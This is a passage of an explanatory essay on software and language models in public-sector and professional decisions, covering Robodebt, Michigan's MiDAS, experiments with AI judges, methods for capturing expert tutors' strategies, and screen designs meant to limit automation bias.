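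In cases that lasted up to 145 days, the model agreed with her on 80% of the notes. Some of that agreement is luck, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance on about half the notes, was 0.60. It fell to 0.40 in cases lasting roughly eight to thirteen months and was 0.47 in the longest ones. Longer cases had drifted away from their plans. For instance, a parent under house arrest could no longer make the visits a plan called for, and the caseworker had to deal with the new problems instead. The model tended to count notes about these problems as progress on the old plan.

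The study is weak evidence of what current models can do. The notes were too sensitive to send elsewhere, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a 2024 model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. They had also removed the names, so the model often couldn't identify which parent a note was about. Better models don't need a separate rule for every situation and are much less likely to misinterpret unfamiliar situations.

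A plan called for two separated parents to use a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. The agency's staff on the research team thought frontline workers might count this as progress but managers might not. No model could resolve this disagreement, because the agency hasn't decided whether it counts.

### Who answers for the weighing of values

When software makes a decision that involves values, its designers have already weighed them. Bovens and Zouridis made this point about Dutch student grants. They distinguish street-level bureaucracies, where officials decide cases face to face, from screen-level ones, where officials decide with a computer's guidance, and system-level ones, where the computer decides. In a system-level bureaucracy, the people who turn the law into code exercise their discretion once, for every future case, without meeting anyone affected.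 Bovens and Zouridis worried that this gives an agency something close to the power to make law.

The Allegheny tool contains several such choices. Its designers display the highest score in the family rather than the average, so one child's history can lead an investigator to visit the whole family. Setting the threshold for a supervisor's approval at 17 instead of 18 would subject more harmless families to a visit, and setting it at 19 would leave more children at risk. Data can show how many families and children each threshold would affect, but someone still has to judge how many families it is acceptable to frighten in order to protect one child.

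*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) gives the example of a police force that wants to treat all crime equally. The force could send officers where they will make the most arrests, or make them equally likely to respond to a crime in any district. These policies would send patrols to different streets even if the force used the same accurate crime predictions for both.

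Defenders of automation can reply that it is easier to hold someone accountable for a threshold than for a caseworker's private sense of fairness. A council can debate whether the threshold should be 17 or 18, and a court can review it. Nobody debated whether a Dutch girl should get a smaller grant because she could sew. This is a good argument for publishing the choices built into any tool, but it is weaker for a standard such as "good cause", which legislators often leave vague on purpose so that someone can consider the individual case. If a programmer fixes its meaning in advance, the claimant loses the individual consideration that legislators intended.

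### How Robodebt created false debts

An error in a program affects everyone the program covers, as the misread rule on Dutch students' travel expenses did. The best-documented case of such an error is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

Australians on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The government's system compared these reports with the tax office's record of the person's income for the whole year. If the two didn't seem to match, the person had to explain the difference, sometimes for work they had done years earlier. If they couldn't produce the evidence, the system calculated a debt as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

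A hypothetical shop assistant earns $1,200 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the remaining 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives $500 each time. The rules let her earn $150 a fortnight before her payment is cut by 50 cents for every further dollar.

- Her income for the year is 13 × $1,200 = $15,600.
- Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $600 each.
- On $600, she would lose half of $450, or $225, from each payment.
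- Over 13 payments, the system concludes that she owes 13 × $225 = $2,925.

She owes nothing. The average is right only for someone whose income never changes, which is unlikely for people who claim benefits for part of a year.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The royal commission on the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). The commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). In the preface, reproduced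 in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

### How Michigan's software found fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software decide whether people had lied. The agency introduced the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013. A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), relying on the suing workers' account.

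MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. One method was to spread three months of a worker's pay evenly over the weeks, the same mistake as in Robodebt. MiDAS then sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking because they no longer received benefits. If the person didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud. The state could then demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

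The agency stopped making these fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Where staff had taken some part in the decision, about 44% of the findings were wrong.

### What the automation caused and what it didn't

Robodebt is weak evidence that software can't exercise discretion, although people often cite both scandals as proof. Calculating a benefit from a fortnight's income is routine, and the system failed because it didn't have that figure. MiDAS is a better example because fraud requires intent. Judging intent means considering what a person knew and why she wrote what she did, but the software inferred intent when claimants didn't reply.

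Much of the harm came from policy. A clerk who averaged a year's income by hand would have calculated the same false debt. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the commission's report, as quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Making averaging sufficient proof was a policy decision, and it left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Tribunals rejected such debts in many cases and lawyers warned that the scheme was unlawful, but the government continued it. Michigan's fourfold penalty was also set by law, not by software. The 44% error rate in cases involving staff suggests that the agency's rules would have produced many false findings even without full automation, although those cases may have differed from the fully automatic ones.

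Before automation, the Australian department carried out about 20,000 of these reviews a year. At its peak, the new system started about that many a week. Automation also removed the staff member who might have phoned an employer or noticed that a claimant hadn't opened her online account in a year. These policies would still have been unjust without automation, but no agency could have hired enough people to apply them so widely.

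One advantage of repeated errors is that someone who finds one can correct them all. In 2020 the Australian government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. It couldn't have done that for 400,000 separate mistakes by individual clerks, because there would have been no list of them. But the tribunals had identified the error years before the government corrected it.

### Human decisions are not a safe standard

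Software looks worse than it is when compared with a wise and attentive official. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collect evidence that professionals who judge the same case often disagree widely. When 208 American federal judges read the same 16 invented cases, the average sentence was seven years, and the average difference between two randomly chosen judges was more than three and a half years. Among asylum judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%.

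An applicant's future may depend on who picks up her file. Software can remove that element of chance if it treats the same case the same way each time. In one study that Posner and Saran cite, some 2024 language models changed their answers to up to half of the legal questions when asked again, but newer models are much more consistent.

### A language model as judge

Posner and Saran have tested language models on cases that real judges had already decided in experiments. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal by a general convicted of assisting war crimes. They varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the general was remorseful or had mocked the court. His remorse had no bearing on the legal question.

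When the defendant was a remorseful general and precedent supported his conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40% of the judges did (Posner and Saran, 2026, the journal version of *Judge AI*). The researchers then told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, but it mentioned the general's remorse and dismissed it. The model's decisions were closer to those of law students, who had also followed precedent, than to those of judges.

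A successor study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case. A woman has been badly injured in a car accident, and a judge must decide which of two states' laws applies. One would give her the full $750,000 for her suffering, and the other caps the sum at $250,000. About a fifth of the judges had to follow a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The others had a flexible standard that pointed, less firmly, to the state where both parties lived.

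GPT-5 chose the correct state's law in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap on damages in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. They may have been reluctant to cut a disfigured woman's compensation by two-thirds.

Posner and Saran doubt that all of these judges were wrong. The flexible standard arguably allowed them to choose the other state. If so, GPT-5's perfect score partly measures agreement with the people who designed the experiment. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. But GPT-5 also applied the strict rule perfectly, and the judges did not. Only about 13 judges were given that rule, but the difference was statistically significant. The result is fairly good evidence that current models can apply law to established facts more reliably than judges working under time pressure.

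The study is weaker evidence about discretion, because the model received settled facts and a written argument from each side, and the researchers counted only one answer as correct. A caseworker deciding whether to excuse a late claim must first establish the facts, and the claimant's hardship is part of the legal question rather than a distraction from it.

GPT-4.1, an older model in the same study, was right in 50% of runs, about the same as the judges. But it was right every time under the flexible standard and wrong every time under the strict rule, apparently because it always favoured the state where the two people lived. A court that followed it would have made the same error in every strict-rule case, and an overall accuracy figure would not have shown this.

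Posner and Saran conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support judges rather than replicate them. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that language models are not yet fit for any use in judges' chambers. Some courts already use AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks, according to a review described in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026).

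### Which objections better models can answer

The objection about unforeseen cases is weakening fastest. It was decisive against programs that applied fixed rules, but a model that can read a whole file and reason about it will often recognise that a case is unusual. The remaining question is whether it then flags the case for human help. The objection about missing facts is also weakening where someone has written the facts down or could give them to the model in an interview.

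No model, however capable, can learn from existing records what would have happened if the agency had treated people differently. An agency can find out only by changing how it makes some decisions, for example by assigning cases to staff at random.

Language models move the proxy problem from training to evaluation. An office no longer has to train a model on past placements, because it can ask a language model directly whether a child seems to be in danger. But to check whether the answers are accurate, the office needs a record of which children were in danger, and the available records are still of placements, repeat calls and hospital visits.

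As models improve, each kind of error becomes rarer but may occur in more offices, because many offices buy the same few models. An error rate of 1% in a scheme the size of Robodebt would still affect 4,000 people. They would probably also find it harder to convince anyone that the system was wrong about them, since it would be right about nearly everyone else.

The objection about values applies even if the software is accurate. A model can set out the arguments for excusing a late claim, perhaps better than most caseworkers, but someone still has to decide how much hardship should count and answer for that choice. That person needn't be the caseworker, since a legislature could set the standard and a minister could answer for how the software applies it. Australia's government eventually answered for Robodebt with an apology and a $1.2 billion settlement, but by then many people had spent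 years being pursued for money they didn't owe.

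## Building expert strategies into a language model

Software can help professionals without outperforming the best of them, if it passes on what the best do to everyone else. The advice to support judgement with tools that carry expert strategies relies on this. But someone has to identify those strategies first, and experts often can't describe them. An experienced caseworker who asks about a gap in a claimant's payslips may only be able to explain that something looked wrong. Her knowledge of what to look for and what to ask about first is tacit.

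Researchers draw out this knowledge with cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods that identify the decisions behind an expert's visible actions. An expert asked for her general principles may just repeat her training manual, so the interviewer usually has her work on real cases and asks about each choice while she still remembers it.

### Four teachers and three questions

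*Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used cognitive task analysis to study how good teachers respond when a child gets a maths problem wrong. The tutoring conversations it analysed came from a company whose tutors teach American primary-school children by text chat, mostly in schools with many poor families. The tutors often answered a mistake with a stock phrase such as "That was a good effort", which contained nothing about the maths.

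Four maths teachers took part, three with more than eight years' experience and one with six. Two of them developed the method with the researchers over several months. They received about 20 conversations at a time and rewrote each tutor's reply to make it more useful and caring. In regular meetings, they then discussed with a researcher what the teachers had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why.

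Patterns appeared after four meetings. The teachers first inferred how well the child understood the problem, then chose a response, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question. They also used the same technique for different purposes. For example, a question might hint at one child's mistake but help the teacher diagnose another's.

The researchers turned this into a model called Bridge, which consists of three decisions: what error the child made, which strategy the teacher should use and what the strategy is intended to achieve. Teachers choose from 7 options for the error, 11 for the strategy and 11 for the intention. The other two teachers then tried the model on new conversations and could use it easily.

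In simplified notation, Bridge describes a teacher's reply as

r ~ p(r | h, e, s, i)

Here r is the reply, h the conversation so far, e the error, s the strategy and i the intention. The teacher's reply is one of a range of possible replies, and everything to the right of the bar affects how likely each one is. Someone who goes straight from the conversation to a reply is working from p(r | h). The formula reflects the claim that two teachers may answer the same child differently because they have made different decisions that no transcript shows.

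For each of 700 real conversations, teachers then recorded their three decisions and wrote a reply. This took two to ten minutes per conversation at $40 an hour, so labelling the whole set once would cost between about $900 and $4,700, which many agencies could afford.

### From a wrong answer to a reply

In one conversation, the tutor asks for 15 − 6 and the pupil answers, "it is 11?" Wang and colleagues classify the error as a guess because the pupil sounds unsure.

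The teacher next chooses a strategy. She could just correct the number, but a pupil who is guessing needs a way to find the answer. In this case, she starts at 15 and counts down six numbers to 9. The researchers print only her reply, but it fits the strategy "provide a strategy" and the intention of helping the pupil understand how to solve the problem. If the pupil had seemed to know the method and made a slip, a minor correction might have been enough.

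The researchers supplied these decisions to the language model without retraining it, by adding a sentence to its instructions that named the error, the strategy and the intention. They then gave it the conversation. With a teacher's decisions, OpenAI's GPT-4 told the pupil that 11 was close, split 15 into 10 and 5, took 6 from the 10, and added the 5 back to get 9. Without them, it congratulated the pupil and confirmed that the answer was 11. Newer models rarely get such a sum wrong, so the more lasting difference is that only the first reply shows the pupil a method.

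The example also shows a weakness in the menus. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger would work out 6 − 5 = 1 in the ones column, keep the 1 in the tens column and get exactly 11. If this pupil did that, she wasn't guessing, and counting down would give her the right answer without correcting her method. The menu has no option for this error because it describes how well a pupil understands, not which mathematical mistake she made. The researchers kept the categories general so that tutors who aren't experts in the subject could use them for any topic.

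### Whose decisions improved the replies

To test the framework, the researchers asked teachers recruited online to compare each new reply with the original tutor's, without knowing who had written either. The teachers rated which one they would rather send on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer the original) to 2 (strongly prefer the new one), so a score of 0 means no improvement on the tutor. For each score in the table, three teachers rated each of 40 replies.

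| Who made the three decisions | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| A teacher | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| The model itself | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Chance | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Replies written entirely by the expert teachers scored 1.26, so giving GPT-4 only their decisions closed more than half of the gap between its score and theirs. GPT-4 did worse with random decisions than with none, so it didn't improve merely because its instructions were longer. The drop from expert to random decisions is 97% according to the paper's abstract, but 66% when calculated from the scores in the table.

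GPT-4 did about as well with its own decisions as with a teacher's; the difference of 0.07 across 40 replies could easily be chance. It apparently needed teachers to specify which decisions to make, but not to make them for each pupil. An agency could therefore interview its experts once instead of consulting them on every case. The result also weakens the argument that an expert must choose the strategy in each case, because on this measure the expert's choice added no clear benefit once the menus existed.

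There are two reasons to be cautious about this. GPT-3.5 scored lower with its own decisions than with none, because it chose to correct the mistake almost every time. The expert teachers also varied their approach more than any of the models did. A pupil who gets the same kind of question after every mistake may tire of it over many lessons, which ratings of single replies can't show.

The experiment also did not show that the menus had to come from experts. GPT-4 gave a reason for each of its decisions before it wrote a reply, and reasoning in steps often improves a model's answers whatever the steps are. To find out how much the teachers contributed, the researchers would have needed to compare their menus with ones written by a model or a person with no teaching experience.

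### The Tutor CoPilot trial

Teachers may like a reply that teaches a child nothing, so *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool based on Bridge with real pupils at the same tutoring company.

Tutor CoPilot is a button in the tutor's chat window. When the tutor presses it, the software removes names from up to ten recent messages and sends them to GPT-4 with the lesson topic and a strategy from the menu. The tutor sees three suggested replies, each using a different strategy. She can edit one, ask for another, pick a different strategy or ignore them all, and nothing reaches the pupil until she sends it. In an early pilot, the suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which frustrated tutors who had a child waiting. The researchers fixed this before the trial.

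A randomly chosen group of tutors got the button. The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 and covered 783 tutors, 1,013 pupils and 4,136 sessions. The main measure was a short test at the end of a lesson, which pupils had to pass without help before moving on. Pupils passed in 66% of sessions with tutors who had the button and in 62% of sessions with tutors who did not.

Tutors who had the button used it in only about 29% of their sessions. The researchers assume that the button made no difference when unused, so they divide the overall gain of 4 points by 0.29 to estimate a gain of about 14 points where tutors used the tool. The tutors with the button had also received extra training, which could have helped even when they didn't use the button, but the researchers think its effect was small.

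The pass rate for lower-rated tutors rose from 56% to 65%, about the same as for higher-rated tutors without the tool. The highest-rated tutors showed little sign of a gain. But the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant, so it is still unclear from this trial whether weaker tutors benefit more.

The researchers also used software to classify the tutors' messages. Tutors with the tool were about 10% more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking, and about 10% less likely to offer generic encouragement. Requests to explain made up only about 3% of messages, so the increase is roughly three more requests per thousand messages. That seems too small to account for the higher pass rate by itself. The tool may have helped mainly by improving explanations, which the tutors praised in interviews but the software didn't grade. The tutors also said some suggestions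 were "too smart" for the children, so they had to simplify them.

The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, compared with at least $4,800 per teacher for a typical coaching programme, so even a small gain would justify the expense.

The evidence that pupils learned anything lasting is much weaker. Before the trial, the researchers registered the year-end maths test as their main outcome, and they found no significant gain on it. But the trial had little chance of detecting one, because pupils saw different tutors from one session to the next and most spent little or no time with a tutor who had the tool. Wang and colleagues estimate that a full year with it would raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on a test with a standard deviation of 17. They would need about 16,000 pupils to confirm this. They also assume that passing more lesson tests causes higher year-end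 scores, but the two may only be correlated.

No pupils in the trial learned from AI alone, so the result is evidence that AI improved human tutoring (augmentation), but not that the combination outperforms both humans and AI working alone (synergy). An AI tutor working under human supervision might have done better or worse. The trial also provides little evidence about experienced teachers, since the tutors had worked for the company for less than two years on average.

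### Guidance inferred from what experts do

Bridge relies on teachers being able to explain how they make decisions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) doubt that they can, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". If Polanyi was right, a model might learn more from what teachers wrote to pupils than from what they said in interviews.

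The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 of the Bridge conversations, each with the tutor's original reply and an expert teacher's better one. They asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking, and it produced eight instructions, which included acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and checking that the pupil has understood.

They then recruited people who had never tutored maths and had each reply to five pupils' mistakes. One group received the eight instructions, another received Bridge's menus, and a third received no guidance. Each group had 85 to 99 people after exclusions. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers averaged the two scores. They measured the gap between novices and experts by subtracting the novice's score from the expert's on the same conversation.

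Without guidance, the gap between novices and expert teachers was 0.84 points. It was 0.43 with Bridge's menus and −0.09 with the inferred instructions, so novices with those instructions scored about as well as the experts. The 0.52-point difference between the menus and the inferred instructions was statistically significant.

Another group received instructions that GPT-4o had written from its general knowledge of teaching, without seeing any conversations. Their gap was 0.48, about the same as with the menus. The Bridge experiment lacked this comparison, and the result is a reason to doubt that months of interviews are worth paying for.

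But the result depends heavily on which replies GPT-4o rated highly. The advantage over the menus was 0.82 points for caring, while the difference in usefulness was not significant. The inferred instructions tell tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from people who had them opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The Tutor CoPilot trial classed generic encouragement as a low-quality strategy. Novices may therefore have closed some of the gap by sounding like good teachers rather than by teaching better.

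Cho and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring by asking eight people with maths tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Scoring by Grok, another company's model, gave a similar overall pattern, but the models may share a bias towards warm replies.

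The comparison also put the interviews at a disadvantage. Bridge's menus were meant for classifying decisions, but the novices received them as a bare list of 29 options. The inferred guidance was a set of instructions in a sensible order, and the teachers' account might have worked just as well if it had been rewritten in that form. The expert replies that GPT-4o learned from were also not independent of the interviews, because teachers wrote them while working through Bridge's three decisions.

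The records seem to have added something specific to maths. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, guided either by the inferred instructions or by general tips from a Georgia college's page for training tutors. The two did equally well overall, but the inferred instructions led to more useful replies and the college's tips to more caring ones, a difference that would matter to a teacher.

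Other variations suggest how to infer guidance well. The results were poor and unstable with only one to three conversations, then improved and levelled off with more, so an agency may not need thousands of examples. Forcing GPT-4o to summarise the experts' thinking in exactly three steps made the guidance worse. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, inferred instructions that were less effective than Bridge's menus.

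### Spreading the habits of the best workers

Customer support is a good place to study this idea at scale because companies store the chats and can count how many problems each worker solves. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents while a business software company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, and agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't have it.

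The weaker agents also began to write more like the best ones. This suggests that the model learned good agents' habits from past chats and passed them on without anyone having to describe them. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the past chats for the model to learn from. For the rarest problems, the model sometimes had too few examples to suggest anything.

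The best agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell a little. Yet they followed the suggestions more closely over time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems.

The company introduced the assistant in stages rather than at random, so a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba is a useful check. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied agents who handle returns, refunds and delivery problems by chat. Agents with an AI assistant worked faster and received better customer ratings, but their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to come back with the same problem within three days. As with the novice tutors, the assistant improved the experience of the conversation more clearly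 than its outcome.

Weaker agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, ratings fell and more customers had to come back. These agents handle several chats at once, and those who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer, which may have interrupted a routine that already worked. An office introducing such a tool should look at its best staff separately, because an improvement in the average could hide the harm to their work, and should let them switch the tool off.

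All of this work is easier for a language model to copy than a caseworker's. Refunds follow a standard procedure and maths problems have right answers, but an office may never learn whether it was right to excuse a late claim.

### When to interview and when to use records

If the benefits office wants its question tool to suggest what its best caseworkers would ask about a claim, it should first check whether its records show both what those caseworkers knew at the time and what they did. A model needs both to infer an expert's strategy. Tutoring chats show almost all of this. A claim file usually contains the documents and the decision, but not the phone call in which the caseworker asked about March. A model that has only the file would have to guess why she believed the claimant.

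Interviews are the better source if the records leave out important steps, if the cases are rare, or if the reason matters as much as the action. The office could give three good caseworkers 20 closed files with the later phone notes removed and have them write down what they would ask. An interviewer would then go through each question with them, as in the Bridge meetings, and ask what they noticed, what they wanted to do about it, and why.

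An assistant can also ask experts for their reasons while they work. *ClearFairy* (Son, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for website and app designers. The designers talk aloud as they work, and when they don't explain a decision well enough, the assistant asks a short question or proposes a reason for them to confirm. In a study with 12 professionals, the share of decisions with a sufficient explanation rose from 13.9% to 83.2%. The designers accepted 85% of the reasons the assistant proposed, sometimes after revising them.

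People can accept a plausible explanation of their decision even when it wasn't the real reason. A caseworker might agree that she questioned a claimant because two dates conflicted, when she had actually reacted to his accent. The office can test for this by checking whether she asks the same question in other files with conflicting dates.

If the office has both usable records and willing experts, it should use both. A model can draft guidance from the records, and the caseworkers can then mark what is wrong or missing. Most people find it easier to correct a description of their work than to write one from nothing, which may be why the Bridge study had teachers rewrite other people's replies. The final guidance should be in plain sentences so any caseworker can read it and object.

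### Testing the guidance

The office should first try the guidance with experienced caseworkers who didn't help write it, on files that weren't used to create it, because it may cover only one team's habits.

It should then compare four versions of the tool on the same files: one without guidance, one with a page of general interviewing tips, one with guidance that the model wrote from its own knowledge, and one with the experts' guidance. Caseworkers can rate the suggested questions without knowing which version produced them. They should score usefulness and tone separately, since Cho and colleagues' overall average did not show where the gain was. If the experts' guidance does no better than the tips, the office does not need to keep it up to date.

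Ratings only show which questions caseworkers like. The office also needs to test whether the questions bring out facts that change decisions, and whether those decisions are more often correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of correct decisions from 62% to 66%, it would need about 2,250 cases with the tool and 2,250 without. Detecting a rise from 56% to 65% would take about 460 in each group. If each caseworker handles many of the cases, the numbers should be higher, because one unusually good caseworker can affect hundreds of results. A small office would have to run the test with other offices.

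### Whose strategies count as expert

The Bridge researchers chose teachers for their experience and the variety of schools they had taught in, but don't report how much those teachers' pupils had learned. Experience is a weak test of expertise, and in the studies that Grove and colleagues reviewed, formulas beat both experienced professionals and beginners.

It would be better to choose experts by their results, but some measures of results are misleading. If the benefits office chose the caseworkers who close the most claims, the tool might learn from people who are fast because they ask no questions. Appeals are also a poor guide, because they reveal some wrong refusals but no wrong awards. The office could instead have a panel re-decide a random sample of each caseworker's files and see whose decisions match the panel's most often. This comparison would be fair only if the office had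 assigned claims at random. Otherwise, the caseworker with the easiest claims would look like the expert.

Good caseworkers may also disagree because they weigh values differently. One might ask a claimant who filed late about her mother's illness, hoping to find good cause, while another asks only for the dates. A model that learns from both caseworkers' files may follow the one who has closed more claims, even though nobody chose that as the policy. Interviews work better here because asking caseworkers for their reasons reveals the disagreement. Managers can then settle it in writing, or have the tool show both questions and let the caseworker choose.

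Records can also contain habits that nobody should spread. If the Dutch officials who reduced a girl's grant because she could sew her own clothes had done the same to every girl who sewed, a model would have learned this as an expert strategy. Before the office uses any inferred guidance, someone should read it line by line and test it on pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's sex, name or nationality. If the suggested questions differ within a pair, the office has to find out why.

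## Giving advice so that the professional still judges

Suppose the benefits office has tested its guidance and now has a tool whose advice is usually right. The caseworker still has to follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and the design of the screen affects how well she does both. The office must decide whether to show the advice before or after she forms her own view, whether she has to ask for it, how many options to show, and whether to include a score, reasons or evidence.

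### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias affects even specialists. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggested mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Margondai and colleagues report that accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were right and between 20% and 45% when they were wrong, depending on the radiologists' experience. The most experienced radiologists were the most accurate when the suggestions were wrong, but they still misrated more than half of those mammograms. Because the suggestions did not come from a real AI, the experiment shows how radiologists react to wrong suggestions but not how often they would receive them.

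A better tool can make people less careful. In an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022), recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully, and judged them less accurately, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Checking a tool that is nearly always right seldom turns up an error, so people have little reason to do it. An office therefore can't assume that upgrading the model will improve its decisions.

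Professionals also ignore good advice. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a radiology experiment, AI predictions didn't improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

### Caseworkers who explained the score away

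In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child-welfare workers meet to decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would go into care within two years. These teams read the family's history and the new report, agreed on a provisional decision, and only then opened the score.

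The teams welcomed scores that matched their decision and never questioned them. They had little use for scores in the middle of the range, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the risk as a percentage (below 5% for scores under 9 and 35% for a score of 20), but nobody discussed the percentages.

When a score contradicted their decision, the workers looked for faults in the tool. One team dropped a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were "from the past". Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and the researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions.

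Some of the workers' objections were sound. The tool couldn't process the new report, so its score didn't account for an injury described there. Other objections were mistaken. For example, the model didn't use criminal records, but there was an assumption that a parent's record had raised the score. The researchers didn't follow the children, so they can't say whether the teams were right to keep their decisions. They also studied only one county, soon after the tool was introduced. Still, it is a bad habit for a team to question only the scores it disagrees with, because it won't notice when it has made the same mistake as the tool.

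Supervisors in Northampton County made more use of a score they received alongside the case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals, in which the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, although this may be partly because children in foster care were no longer living at home.

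The two counties probably differ in too many other ways to tell whether the timing of the score caused their different results. But in both, high scores had the most influence. An office shouldn't expect a risk score to settle borderline cases, the ones where staff most want help.

### Before or after the professional's own view

Seeing the advice first can draw a caseworker's attention to something she would have missed, but she may then read the file looking for support for the advice.

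Deciding first avoids that risk but saves no time. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, about ten of them before they saw any score. Deciding first adds little work if the caseworker has to read the whole file anyway, because she only needs to note her provisional answer and a reason.

Asking people to decide first is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. In one design, people decided before they saw the advice. In another, they saw it only if they requested it, and in the third, they had to wait for it.

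People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice with an explanation or a note of its uncertainty. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. An office that chooses a design by surveying its staff may therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't.

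Professionals who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still abandon a correct answer. In the pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether a value was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

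The balance was better in a study of 46 doctors, most of them experienced in dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had the doctors answer questions alone, then showed them the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

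In a trial with 70 clinicians, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave some clinicians the AI's opinion before they formed their own and others afterwards. The AI then wrote a synthesis showing where the two opinions agreed and differed. According to a summary of the trial, accuracy was 85% when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for clinicians using ordinary resources.

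The three-point gap between the orders is too small to show which is better. The synthesis may have made the order less important, because it showed clinicians in both groups every disagreement. *AI Consilium* (2026) notes in its review of such trials that neither order clearly beat the AI alone.

Asking for the caseworker's view first also leaves a record of what she thought before she saw the advice. Without this record, the office can't tell whether the tool corrects her mistakes or causes new ones.

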